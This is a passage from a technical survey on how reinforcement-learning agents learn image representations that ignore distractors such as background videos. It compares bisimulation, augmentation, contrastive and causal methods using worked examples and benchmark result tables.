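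- The positive distance, Pos, is the average distance to observations with the same relevant state and different noise.
- The negative distance, Neg, is the average distance to observations drawn at random from the agent's experience.

The denoising factor is (Neg − Pos)/(Neg + Pos). The positive distance, Pos, is how far the representation moves on average when only the noise changes. The negative distance, Neg, is how far it moves on average when the observation changes at random. If Pos is 1 and Neg is 4, the factor is 3/5, or 0.6. A perfect encoder has a positive distance of 0 and a factor of 1. A factor of 0 means that changing only the noise moves the representation as far as changing everything. Using both distances keeps an encoder that gives every observation the same representation from getting a perfect score, because both of its distances would be 0 and the factor would be undefined.

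DBC came last overall. SimSR did best on most tasks with numerical input and RAP on most tasks with images, but SAC and DeepMDP were strong competitors even though neither uses a metric. RAP's success is also weak evidence for metric learning, because Luo and colleagues used the settings from RAP's public code and note that one of them almost disables the metric part.

The backgrounds in earlier experiments were fairly easy. Most work on metric methods, including the DBC paper, used greyscale videos, which were not much harder for SAC and DeepMDP than a clean background. Agents' performance also dropped much less between training videos and new ones in greyscale than in colour. An agent can therefore score well in front of a greyscale video without a special method for ignoring it. Random noise in every background pixel was the hardest setting for images.

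Layer normalization, which rescales each representation so that its numbers have a standard average and spread, made more difference than most of the metrics. On a task where a simulated walker has to run and the numerical input is noisy, adding it raised DeepMDP's score from 348 to 776, slightly above SimSR's 761. It also raised DBC's score from 24 to 343, still well below SAC, which scored 635 without normalization and 535 with it.

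In the most direct test, a SAC agent collected data using its own encoder, while a second encoder learned from the same data using only a metric loss. The second encoder didn't affect the agent's behaviour, so all the metric methods learned from data collected by the same kind of agent. The metric losses produced some filtering, but less than self-prediction alone. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally didn't raise the denoising factor further.

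Luo and colleagues ran this isolated test on six tasks with numerical input, so it doesn't directly show what happens with video. But it suggests that the distances were not the useful part of these methods. Predicting rewards and the next representation already covers both conditions of bisimulation and avoids the errors of estimating a distance for every pair.

Researchers are still developing metrics. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026), for example, uses one to guide an agent's exploration.

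### VIBES: bisimulation without distances

Freed and colleagues also drop the distances. Their method, VIBES (Variational Inference for Bisimulation-based Encoded States), modifies Dreamer, a family of methods that learn a predictive model of the agent's surroundings and then train the agent on sequences the model generates. Dreamer trains its representation partly by reconstructing the camera image, which favours encodings that store the video behind the robot. VIBES replaces the reconstruction term with two others.

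The reward sufficiency term is high when the current representation and action are enough to predict the reward. The dynamics sufficiency term compares two predictions of the next representation. With c_t for the representation at step t and a_t for the action, it is:

log p(c_t | c_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) − log q(c_t | the full history)

The first prediction, p, comes from the dynamics model, which receives only the previous representation and action. The second, q, comes from a separate network called the adversary, which also receives all the earlier images and actions. With a perfect adversary, the average of this term is at most zero. It reaches zero when the previous representation contains everything in the history that helps to predict the next representation, and the dynamics model uses all of that information.

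Suppose the representation of a swinging pole includes its angle but not its speed. The dynamics model then can't predict the next angle well. The adversary can infer the speed from earlier images, so it predicts better and the term falls below zero. To raise the term back toward zero, the encoder has to add the speed to the representation. The network is called an adversary because improving its predictions lowers the score that the encoder and dynamics model are trained to raise. Training alternates between updating the adversary and updating the other two.

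Suppose a video plays behind the pole. If the representation omits the video, the term is zero, because the next representation contains nothing about the video for the adversary to predict better than the dynamics model. The term is also zero if the representation includes the current frame and the next frame is predictable, because the dynamics model can then predict the next frame as well as the adversary can. The term therefore does not train the encoder to add the video, or to remove it when it is predictable.

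This is why the main theorem about VIBES doesn't imply that the encoder drops distractors. Under the theorem, if perfect predictions are possible and the training data cover every situation, the best encoders group histories into a valid bisimulation. But a valid bisimulation doesn't have to be the coarsest one, so an encoder that preserves the whole history, including any distractors, also satisfies the theorem, just as putting each of the 20,000 park states in its own group satisfies the bisimulation rule.

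A limit on how much information each representation can carry pushes the encoder to discard the video. Each representation is a vector of 50 numbers, scaled to length 1, and the encoder then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number. This noise makes similar representations hard to tell apart, so encoding the video leaves less capacity for encoding the pole.

Freed and colleagues do not prove that the bottleneck removes distractors, so experiments have to test whether VIBES filters them out. The noise also means that the theorem's condition of perfect prediction never holds exactly in any nontrivial task, because any history could, with a tiny probability, have produced any representation. A second theorem, which covers imperfect prediction, shows that training reduces the information missing from the representation as far as the encoder and the models allow, but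 it doesn't limit how much reward the agent might lose.

### Results on the Distracting Control Suite

Freed and colleagues trained VIBES on the Distracting Control Suite at the easy setting, with all three kinds of distractor moving at once. Four videos played during training and four different ones during testing. The table gives average returns, out of a maximum of about 1,000. The second column excludes the target-reaching task, where VIBES had an unusually large lead.

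| Method | All six tasks | Without the reaching task |
|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 655 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 542 |
| HRSSM | 599 | 599 |
| CoRe | 586 | 635 |
| VIBES with image reconstruction | 417 | 428 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 266 |
| DBC | 68 | 64 |

HRSSM comes from *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024). It adds a bisimulation-style loss to DreamerV3 and trains the representation of a partly masked image sequence to match that of the full sequence. Freed and colleagues ran HRSSM, DreamerV3 and DBC themselves, but took the scores for CoRe, a contrastive method, from an earlier paper.

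VIBES has the highest average. Its lead over HRSSM is statistically significant overall, but reaching is the only individual task on which it is significant. Across the other five tasks, VIBES is only 20 points ahead of CoRe, which did significantly better at making the walker walk (744 against 574). DBC's low score is consistent with Luo and colleagues' ranking, on a benchmark with moving cameras and changing colours as well as backgrounds.

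The altered versions of VIBES show where its advantage over DreamerV3 comes from. With image reconstruction in place of the adversarial objective, VIBES scored 417, 140 points more than DreamerV3. This version and DreamerV3 have the same kind of objective, so other design differences, such as the form of the representation, probably account for much of that gap. Removing reconstruction and the adversary raised the score to 606. That version relies on predicting the reward and the next representation, the two tasks that made DeepMDP competitive in Luo and colleagues' study. Adding the adversary raised the score to 701.

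Reconstruction wasn't harmful in every task. The cheetah ran almost as well with it as without it (469 against 489), and the walker's average was higher with it (639 against 574), though that difference was not statistically significant. Freed and colleagues leave open the question of when reconstruction remains competitive.

They suggest that the adversary helps most when images show the relevant state imperfectly, for example when the moving camera or background obscures the robot. If the images always revealed the full state and the physics had no randomness, the adversary's part of the objective would be constant, so it would not change the best solution.

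### What the representation keeps

A second set of experiments used Realistic ManiSkill, in which a simulated robot arm lifts a cube or turns a tap in front of photographed indoor scenes. The scene changes between attempts but stays still during each one. Training and testing used the same 88 scenes, so the experiments didn't test how well the agents handle new scenes.

Freed and colleagues looked for traces of the background in the representations. For each of 5,000 camera frames, they found the five frames from other attempts with the closest representations and counted how often these showed the same room. On the cube task, the share was 8.0% for VIBES and 40.9% for a DreamerV3 model with about 10.5 million learned parameters. On the tap task, it was 5.6% and 41.0%. An encoder that ignored the background would score about 1.1%, or one in 88. VIBES therefore removed much more of the background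 than DreamerV3, but not all of it.

The agents' scores did not show a matching advantage. VIBES scored 562 on the cube task and 757 on the tap task, compared with 607 and 851 for DreamerV3, but neither difference was statistically significant. VIBES had less than a third as many parameters. It also had about half as much simulator experience, because the two methods received the same number of training updates but collected data at different rates.

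DreamerV3's performance seems to have depended on its size. A version with about 0.7 million parameters scored 435 on the cube task and only 105 on the tap task. Storing the background appears to hurt a small model's performance because, unlike a larger model, it lacks room for both the background and the task. The larger DreamerV3 performed about as well as VIBES while still organizing much of its representation around the room, so an agent can perform well without removing irrelevant content.

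## Can augmentation and contrastive learning teach an agent what to ignore?

Bisimulation methods use rewards to work out which situations are equivalent. In data augmentation and contrastive learning, a designer decides this in advance by choosing pairs of observations that should count as the same. Training then makes the agent treat the observations in each pair alike, so it learns to ignore whatever differs between them.

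A designer can choose the wrong image pairs. For example, training a self-driving car on recoloured copies of its camera images teaches it to ignore colour, which is right for buildings but wrong for traffic lights. With well-chosen pairs, both augmentation and contrastive learning can make agents much less sensitive to distractors, but the benefit is less reliable for distractors that don't resemble those in the pairs.

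### Pairs made by altering an image

The simplest pair is an image and a slightly shifted copy. A random shift adds a border around the image and crops the result back to the original size at a random position, so the picture moves by a few pixels. Agents trained on cropped or shifted images with RAD or DrQ, two methods from 2020, needed less experience to learn their tasks. With stronger alterations, agents often needed more.

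Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, take from DrQ the condition that makes such a pair valid:

Q(s, a) = Q(τ(s), a) for every state s, action a and version of the alteration τ

Here Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The condition means that altering the image must not change the value of any action. Shifting the image slightly meets this condition when the actions are a robot's torques, but not when they are clicks at coordinates, because the coordinates have to move with the image.

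Augmentation methods assume this condition and don't check it. The designer has to know which alterations are harmless.

Small shifts do little to prepare an agent for a video playing behind the robot. A random overlay comes closer by blending the image with an unrelated photograph:

altered image = (1 − δ) × original + δ × photograph

With δ = 0.5, the photograph contributes half the value of every pixel, including those that show the robot. This is much stronger than the blends that halved agents' scores in the Distracting Control Suite.

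SODA, a method from 2021, uses overlays to train the encoder directly. It adds a consistency loss, which penalizes differences between the representations of an altered image and its unaltered original. Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, adapt this loss for their own method. If c is the representation of one version and c′ that of the other, their loss is:

‖ c′/‖c′‖ − c/‖c‖ ‖²

Dividing each list of numbers by its length leaves only its direction. The loss is 0 if the two lists point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles. An encoder that gave every image the same representation would also have a loss of 0, so other parts of the training, such as predicting rewards, have to preserve the useful information.

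### Why strong augmentation disrupts value learning

Many control agents learn by estimating Q. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and reaching state s′, the agent moves its estimate of Q(s, a) toward a target:

y = r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The target relies on the agent's own estimate for the next state, so errors in one estimate can spread to others. To limit this, the agent usually computes the target with a slowly updated copy of its network.

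DrQ and similar methods alter both the current image and the next one. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the next state is worth 10, so the correct target is 10. If the network values the next state at 8 with one overlaid photograph and 12 with another, the targets are 8.2 and 11.8. The agent then trains toward different targets for the same state and action, depending on the photograph. Hansen and colleagues found that targets varied much more in DrQ than in their own method when both used a strong alteration.

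They also identify a problem with training only on altered images. Learning a task from clean images is already hard, and the alterations make it harder. If the network can't fit the altered images well, their errors dominate training and worsen the network's estimates for clean images too.

Their method, SVEA, computes the target from the clean next image and trains on both versions of the current one:

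L = α × [Q(s, a) − y]² + β × [Q(τ(s), a) − y]²

The weights α and β set how much each version counts toward the loss. In the example, the target is now always 10, provided the network values the clean next image correctly. If the network predicts 9.5 from the clean current image and 7 from the altered one, the squared errors are 0.25 and 9. With both weights at 0.5, the loss is 4.625, nearly all of it from the altered image. Training therefore mostly moves the altered image's estimate toward the target, which doesn't depend on the photograph.

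SVEA also trains the policy only on unaltered images. The policy shares an encoder with the value estimates, so it still benefits from the encoder's training on altered images.

### Contrastive pairs from a single frame

Contrastive learning adds observations that should count as different. Its standard loss, InfoNCE, compares a representation q with its match k₊ and with several non-matches k₁, k₂ and so on:

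L = −log [ exp(sim(q, k₊)) / ( exp(sim(q, k₊)) + Σⱼ exp(sim(q, kⱼ)) ) ]

The function sim gives a high number for similar representations. The fraction is the probability of picking the right match if the choice depends on these similarities. If there are three non-matches and all four candidates have the same similarity, the fraction is 1/4 and the loss is 1.39. If the match has a similarity of 2 and the others 0, the fraction is 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. An encoder that gives every image the same representation therefore gets the higher loss.

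CURL (2020) applied this loss to control. It treats two random crops of the same frame as a match and crops of different frames as non-matches. This teaches the encoder to ignore where the crop falls but not the background, because both crops of a frame show the same background. The encoder can even use the background to identify the match. If two frames show the robot in the same pose in front of different videos, CURL still trains the encoder to separate them.

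*Dream to Generalize* (Ha, Kim and Kim, 2025) uses the same loss with different pairs. The paper was posted in 2025 but carries a 2023 copyright from the AAAI conference. Its method, Dr. G, matches a shifted copy of each frame with a copy of the same frame under an overlay, so the two copies show the same robot pose but look very different. Dr. G also learns a predictive model of its surroundings, and a second contrastive loss matches the model's predicted representation of each frame with the encoder's representation of it.

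Ha and colleagues trained agents on plain backgrounds and tested them with videos they had never seen. In the hard setting, the video also replaced the ground under the robot. These are average scores over six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite:

| Method | What training matches | Easy videos | Hard videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Nothing | 116 | 77 |
| CURL | Two crops of a frame | 282 | 59 |
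| SODA | A frame and its altered copy | 493 | 244 |
| Dr. G | A shifted copy and an overlaid copy | 560 | 509 |

CURL did better than plain SAC on the easy videos and slightly worse on the hard ones. The methods that paired each frame with a strongly altered copy did much better in both settings. This pairing may not explain the whole difference, because Dr. G also learns from sequences its model generates, while SODA and CURL do not.

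Ha and colleagues report that Dr. G improved on earlier methods by an average of 117%. This figure covers only the ten combinations of task and setting that Dr. G won. Including the two it lost lowers the average to about 94%.

### Pairs of successive frames

Instead of altering images, a designer can match each frame with the next one from the same episode. The two frames show nearly the same situation, while a frame drawn at random from the agent's experience usually shows a different one. The designer hopes the encoder will learn the features that persist, such as the position of the robot's body.

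A smoothly moving background also persists. Suppose a different video plays in each episode, and an encoder records only the video and not the robot. Two successive frames show almost the same background, so their representations might have a similarity of 5, while frames from different episodes might have a similarity of 0. With three non-matches, the InfoNCE loss is 0.02, close to the minimum of zero. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't favor encoding the robot over the video.

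*STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing only the order of the background frames. The background behind the robot was either a video clip played in order or a random frame from the same clip at each step.

The StarWM method builds on DreamerV3. An attention module divides each image into an 8 × 8 grid and selects the regions that the predictive model receives. The module is trained with a contrastive loss that matches successive frames and a loss for predicting the agent's action from two successive frames. The second loss favours regions that the action changes. A variant called StarWM-R also trains the module to predict the reward.

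The table gives average returns over six Control Suite tasks. Without distractors, DreamerV3 averaged 826.

| Method | Random frames | Smooth video |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 247 | 165 |
| R2-Dreamer | 140 | 574 |
| StarWM | 472 | 437 |
| StarWM-R | 542 | 538 |

The methods were trained for three million steps with smooth video and only one million with random frames, so a method's two scores aren't directly comparable. Still, on the pole swing-up task, StarWM scored 563 with random frames and only 308 with smooth video, despite the longer training. With smooth video, its attention focused near the ends of the track instead of on the cart. Adding reward prediction brought its attention back to the cart and pole and raised the score to 771.

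Zhang and colleagues also removed the contrastive loss while keeping action prediction. With random frames, this made the agent much worse, because the robot was the only thing that stayed consistent from frame to frame. With smooth video, the agent did slightly better without the loss.

A smooth background video can also lead a model to encode the video instead of something the task needs. In the arm-reaching task, a contrastive loss on successive frames can preserve information about the target, because the target stays still during an episode and moves between episodes. But encoding a smooth video satisfies the loss just as well as encoding the target. StarWM scored 690 with random background frames and 391 with smooth video, while StarWM-R scored 789 with smooth video.

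R2-Dreamer, which replaces image reconstruction with a loss that reduces overlap between learned features, had the opposite weakness. It had the highest average with smooth video and the lowest with random frames. Performance with one kind of moving background therefore does little to predict performance with another, even when both use the same clips.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the problem is that observations alone cannot show whether a predictable moving object is a landmark the agent has to follow or a distractor it should ignore. The images look the same in both cases, so the designer has to guess how much weight to give the contrastive loss. Reward prediction helps because the reward depends on the landmark and not on the distractor.

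### Prediction and harder non-matches in CoRe

The non-matches also affect what an encoder learns. Srivastava, Talbott and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Robotic Control from Pixels using Contrastive Recurrent State-Space Models*, introduced CoRe, the contrastive method in the earlier comparison with VIBES. CoRe keeps a running summary of what the agent has seen and done. At each step it does the following:

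1. It uses the previous summary and action to predict a representation of the next image.
2. It encodes the image that actually arrives.
3. It applies a contrastive loss in which the prediction and the actual image are a match.
4. It corrects the summary using the actual image.

The non-matches include every other frame in the batch, even frames from the same episode. Frames from the same episode often show the same background clip, so the encoder can't find the match just by recognizing the clip. It also has to represent what changes from one moment to the next, including the robot's pose. StarWM's non-matches come mostly from other episodes, so its encoder can usually find the match from the clip alone.

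CoRe's pairs still allow the representation to encode the background, since the next frame of a smooth video is partly predictable too. Other losses favour relevant content by training the same representation to predict rewards, actions and future returns.

Srivastava and colleagues tested CoRe on the Distracting Control Suite with moving cameras, backgrounds and colours at medium difficulty. After 500,000 steps, CoRe's average score was 480, compared with 223 for CURL and 89 for SAC trained with RAD's alterations. Replacing the contrastive loss with image reconstruction lowered CoRe's score to 147. Adding a running summary to CURL raised its score only to 232, so memory alone doesn't explain CoRe's lead.

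### Pairs chosen by behaviour

*Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduces policy similarity embeddings (PSE), which use a distance similar to the bisimulation metric but compare actions instead of rewards. Two states are close if the optimal policy acts similarly in both, now and in the steps that follow. A contrastive loss then pairs such states and gives them similar embeddings.

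In the earlier park path example, two views from the same spot match no matter what the ducks are doing, because the walker should take the same steps to the bench. Views from different distances don't match, even if the next step is forward in both, because the walker should stop sooner when starting closer to the bench.

The designer doesn't have to list the distractors, but the method needs a good policy before it can choose the pairs. If the policy's choices depend on the ducks, the pairs will too, as with the policy-dependent metric behind DBC. Srivastava and colleagues add that actions may provide too little information to train an encoder, especially when each action consists of only a few numbers.

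They compared PSE, CoRe and CURL with background videos as the only distractor. The agents trained with either 2 or 60 videos and then faced 30 new ones. These are averages over the six tasks after 500,000 steps:

| Method | 2 training videos | 60 training videos |
|---|---|---|
| PSE | 734 | 719 |
| CoRe | 665 | 855 |
| CURL | 593 | 525 |

PSE led when the agents had seen only two videos. The larger set of videos did not help PSE, but it raised CoRe's score by 190 points. PSE was particularly good at reaching a target, scoring 955 with two videos compared with CoRe's 610. This fits how PSE chooses its pairs, because the right movements depend on where the target is.

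CURL did much better in this experiment than on Ha and colleagues' hard videos. This time its agents trained with videos in the background, so the reinforcement learning signal could also teach the encoder to ignore the videos.

Results can depend heavily on the choice of videos. DBC's published scores with driving videos averaged 472 over five tasks. When Srivastava and colleagues retrained it with the two videos used for PSE, it averaged 193 on the same tasks.

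### Distractors that the training did not cover

Most of these experiments vary the background but keep the type of distractor the same. StarWM's agents were even trained and scored on the same pool of clips. Park and colleagues ran a broader test, training agents without distractors and then exposing them to seven types: changes to the robot's colour, the background's colour, the camera's position, the light's position and the light's colour, as well as background videos and a moving light. They used six Control Suite tasks and four simulated robot-arm tasks from Robosuite, such as opening a door. In the Robosuite tasks, several changes appeared together.

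Their method, VIGOR, builds on TD-MPC2, which plans by predicting how its representation will change over the next few steps. An encoding error therefore carries over into every later prediction. VIGOR shifts all the training images by a few pixels and adds an overlay to half of them. It then uses two consistency losses:

- The encoder must give similar representations to the versions of a frame with and without an overlay.
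- Predictions that start from either kind of image must match the representations of later frames without overlays.

The targets come from images with little or no alteration, as in SVEA. The table shows average returns under the unfamiliar distractors, with ten training runs per task.

| Method | Control Suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| VIGOR | 778 | 132 |
| SRM | 752 | 92 |
| SVEA | 726 | 83 |
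| SimGRL | 710 | 40 |
| HRSSM | 663 | 45 |
| DreamerV3 | 635 | 64 |
| DrQ-v2 | 626 | 41 |
| Dr. G | 624 | 54 |
| TD-MPC2 | 599 | 40 |

VIGOR had the highest average on all ten tasks. Its lead over SRM, which removes bands of fine or coarse detail from training images, was 3.4% on the Control Suite and 43.6% on Robosuite. The Robosuite percentage is larger partly because scores there were low. VIGOR averaged 333 at putting a peg in a hole but only 35 at lifting a cube and 16 at placing a nut on a peg. SVEA, a 2021 method, reached 93% of VIGOR's average on the Control Suite.

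Dr. G's result in Park and colleagues' study is much weaker than in its own paper, where it had the highest average on unfamiliar background videos. Those videos resemble the overlays it trains on. Across the study's seven types of distractor, Dr. G did no better than DrQ-v2, which trains only with small shifts. The two studies also used partly different tasks and amounts of training, so the change in distractors may not explain the whole difference.

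SimGRL shows a similar pattern. It applies overlays to every training image and had the best score on the hard background videos, but its overall average was lower than VIGOR's, and it did no better than unmodified TD-MPC2 on Robosuite.

### Does the choice of alteration still matter?

Park and colleagues describe VIGOR's robustness as "augmentation-agnostic", meaning that it comes from the consistency losses rather than from a particular alteration. To support this, they replaced overlays with either SRM's removal of detail or a random filter that changes colours and textures. All versions kept high average scores on three tasks.

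Their more detailed results don't fully support this description. The version trained with random filters did well when colours changed, but its performance dropped sharply with background videos. A random filter changes the colours of a scene without adding new objects, so training on its pairs doesn't teach the encoder to ignore new objects. The average over all types of distractor partly hides this failure.

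The amount of alteration matters too. Park and colleagues compared four ways of preparing the training images, using two tasks from each collection:

| Training images | Control Suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts on all images | 690 | 113 |
| Overlays on all images | 399 | 149 |
| Shifts and overlays on all images | 516 | 189 |
| VIGOR: shifts on all, overlays on half | 823 | 238 |

On the Control Suite, overlaying every image worked worse than using shifts alone, and scores varied widely. This is consistent with Hansen and colleagues' warning that altered images can dominate training. On Robosuite, where the unfamiliar scenes differ more from the training scenes, overlays helped even without the split. But the split was not enough on its own. Without the two consistency losses, VIGOR scored 627 on the Control Suite tasks and 79 on Robosuite, less than with shifts alone.

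When Park and colleagues replaced the encoder's consistency loss with a contrastive loss based on CURL, the agent did worse on most types of distractor. The contrastive loss matched two shifted copies of a frame, while the consistency loss matched a shifted copy with an overlaid one. Because the test changed both the pairs and the type of loss, it doesn't show that contrastive losses are worse in general.

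Camera rotation caused the clearest failure. None of the methods had trained on rotated views, and all of them, including VIGOR, lost much of their performance. The camera could turn by up to 27 degrees in the easy setting and 72 degrees in the hard one. In some hard views, the robot was entirely out of the picture, so part of the loss reflects missing information that no encoder could recover. VIGOR had coped well with small changes in the camera's position, which resemble the shifts in its training images, but it did not handle rotation well.

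## Can causal methods separate relevant from irrelevant content?

A designer who builds training pairs has to know in advance what the agent should ignore. Causal methods are designed to infer this from data. Some compare several environments and keep the features that relate to the reward and to later states in the same way in all of them. Others keep only the features that the agent's actions affect. Comparing environments can expose a misleading cue if its relationship to the reward or to later states differs between them. Keeping only what the agent affects filters out a lot of irrelevant content, but it can also discard information the agent needs.

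### A misleading green button

Suppose a GUI agent learns to choose between two buttons, one green and one grey, on pages from ten shopping sites. On nine sites the correct button is always green, and on the tenth it is always grey. The labels are a less reliable cue because some are vague. On every site, the button whose label best fits the instruction is correct in 80% of cases.

If each site supplies the same number of pages, clicking green is right 90% of the time overall and following the label is right 80%. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all the pages, so the agent learns to rely heavily on colour. It then fails on any new site that uses grey for the right button.

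The colour rule is right every time on nine sites and never on the tenth, while the label rule is right 80% of the time on every site. This difference between sites shows that colour is a spurious cue, meaning one that predicts the right answer in the training data but may not elsewhere.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned this comparison into a training method. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation for which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. That search is very hard to carry out exactly, so the practical version, IRMv1, adds a penalty to the ordinary error:

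L = sum over environments e of [ R_e(f) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × f) at w = 1)² ]

Here f is the model's score for a button, R_e is its average error in environment e, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and w is a number that multiplies all the scores. If the slope is not zero, slightly raising or lowering w would reduce the error in that environment, so f is not the best possible there.

For the buttons, let the correct score be +1 for the right button and −1 for the wrong one, and let R_e be half the average squared error. A model that uses one cue gives a score of c to the button the cue indicates and −c to the other. The best single value of c over all ten sites is 0.8 for colour and 0.6 for the label.

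| | Colour | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Error on each of the nine sites | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Error on the tenth site | 1.62 | 0.32 |
| Total error over ten sites | 1.80 | 3.20 |
| Total penalty over ten sites | 2.30 | 0 |

Without the penalty, colour has a lower total than the label, 1.80 against 3.20. With λ = 1, colour's total rises to 4.10, so the label's is lower. But if the right button were green on all ten sites, colour would have no penalty either, and the penalty could not distinguish it from the label.

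### Tracing the causes of reward

A control agent needs features that predict later rewards as well as the next one. To find such features, *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) adapts invariant causal prediction, an older statistical method that looks for a set of variables whose relation to a target quantity is the same in every environment. The adapted method looks for the variables that affect the reward, then for the variables that affect those, and continues until it finds no more.

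In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, for example, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward. But the agent also needs the speeds of the cart and pole, because they determine where both will be next.

Zhang and colleagues prove that keeping all of these direct and indirect causes gives a valid bisimulation in every environment of the family, including ones the agent has not seen. The proof relies on three assumptions:

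- Each observation contains enough information to identify the underlying state.
- Variables at one time step affect only the reward at that step and the variables at the next.
- Each environment differs from the normal case by a change to a single variable.

With suitable training environments, the method finds the exact set of causes with high probability. But this version handles only linear relationships between variables that someone has already listed, so it can't start from the pixels of a screenshot. Its running time also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

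For images, Zhang and colleagues train a shared encoder to help predict rewards and next images, along with a separate encoder for each environment's specific features. They also train a classifier to identify the environment from the shared encoder's output, and train the shared encoder to prevent this.

In a test on the simulated cheetah, with two background colours in training and two others in testing, the method predicted the cheetah's movements better than a model trained on the pooled images. With only one training colour, the method had no way to separate the background from the cheetah. IRM improved very slowly on the same problem and was hard to tune.

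Another test added misleading copies of the state variables to the cart-and-pole task. The copies equalled the true values in one training environment, and were twice as large in the other and three times as large in testing. The true values were also noisy, which encouraged reliance on the copies. An agent trained with the method lost much less of its performance in the test environment than one trained on pooled data. These tests are narrow because they used plain colours and simple multiplication instead of the moving videos used to test other methods.

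### How many environments, and how different?

Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee for linear models requires more than d − r + d/r training environments, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the number the representation keeps. If d is 100 and r is 50, that means more than 52 environments. The environments must also differ in ways that are not combinations of one another. Two random halves of the same dataset don't count as two environments, because the same correlations hold in both. Splitting the data by an arbitrary feature creates differences, but it can also introduce new spurious correlations.

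*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that, in the linear case of a standard model of the problem, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor if there are more environments than dimensions of spurious features. If the spurious features of a button were its colour, its size and its two coordinates, five suitably different sites would be enough. With four or fewer, IRM's solution relies partly on spurious features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training error than the best invariant one.

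The situation is worse for nonlinear models, which include nearly all modern neural networks. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a guarantee for them. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that a nonlinear model can come close to the best possible IRM score and behave almost perfectly in training, but be wrong nearly every time once the spurious correlations reverse. To rule this out, the training environments have to cover approximately the whole range of environments where the model will be used.

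More environments don't always help. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) has a small two-cue example that applies directly to the buttons. Suppose the label is right 90% of the time on every site, while colour is right 80% of the time on one training site, 75% on another, and only 10% on a new site.

On the new site, a model that uses only the label has an error of 0.18, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the simplified form of IRM behind IRMv1. The simplified form gives colour more influence than ordinary training does, because a particular mixture of label and colour happens to satisfy its condition on both training sites. Kamath and colleagues prove that such failures can remain even with infinitely many training environments.

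Recent results on text are more encouraging. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) planted misleading cues in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, in three ways for each. They trained models on two environments where the cue was helpful to different degrees, then tested them on data where it pointed to the wrong answer. IRMv1 beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data that resembled the training set, it lost 2.2 to 11.7 points because it no longer relied on a cue that still worked there. When the two environments were identical, it did no better than ordinary training.

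Two environments may have been enough because each experiment inserted only one kind of cue, which fits Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold. Grunenwald and colleagues also trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, so they avoided the nonlinear case, where the theory predicts the most trouble.

The method was less successful with cues that already meant something to the language model. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted the name Morgan Freeman mostly into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler mostly into negative ones. With ordinary training, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 18.6 points. A strong penalty reduced this drop to 4.9 points, although some effects in opposite directions partly cancel in that average. The penalty also lowered accuracy on reviews without inserted names, from 75.9% to 71.6%. Colour on a screen is also often meaningful, as when grey marks a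 button as disabled, so a penalty strong enough to remove colour's influence could also remove useful information.

### Predicting the agent's own actions

Encoders based on inverse dynamics need neither rewards nor several environments. An inverse model predicts the agent's action from an earlier and a later observation. On the park path, the walker's change of position helps predict whether it stepped forward or back, but the ducks' movement does not. An encoder trained only for this prediction therefore does not need to represent the ducks.

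Predicting from one step to the next is not enough, however. Suppose an encoder labels the 20 positions on the path 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and so on. A forward step always leads from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 or from 3 to 1, and a backward step does the reverse. So three codes are enough to predict every step perfectly, even though positions far apart on the path share the same code.

Trying to predict a walker's first step from its starting position and its position several steps later shows the mistake. The fourth and tenth positions both have code 1. A walker who gets from the seventh position to the fourth in three steps must have stepped back first, and one who gets to the tenth must have stepped forward first. The first step can be predicted from the codes only if the encoder gives the fourth and tenth positions different ones.

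The PPE algorithm, from Efroni and colleagues' paper on the exogenous block MDP, trains a classifier to predict which sequence of actions led to an observation. If the classifier can't distinguish two sequences, PPE treats them as leading to the same place and drops one. PPE requires the agent to return to a fixed starting state before each attempt, which is impractical for many real systems.

Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, removed that requirement. Their method, AC-State, minimizes:

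−log P(a_t | f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}); k)

Here x_t is the observation at step t, a_t is the action that follows it, and f is the encoder. The number of steps k is drawn at random from 1 to a chosen maximum. The loss is low when the agent's first action is easy to predict from the two representations. An encoder that copied the whole image would also have a low loss, so AC-State looks for the encoder with the fewest distinct outputs among those with the lowest loss. ACRO, a related method, uses multi-step action prediction to learn from recorded data.

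The original theorem says that, with unlimited data and perfect training, AC-State recovers exactly the part of the state that the agent can control or that affects its control. An obstacle that blocks a robot's arm counts, for example, even if the arm can't move it. The main conditions are:

- The observations come from an exogenous block MDP, so the noise evolves on its own and each image identifies the state.
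- The controllable part has a finite number of states and changes deterministically.
- The agent can get from any controllable state to any other in at most D steps.
- The agent collects its data by trying every action in every controllable state, and its choices don't depend on the noise.

The last condition matters because if the walker always stopped for ducks, the ducks would help predict its actions, and the encoder would keep information about them.

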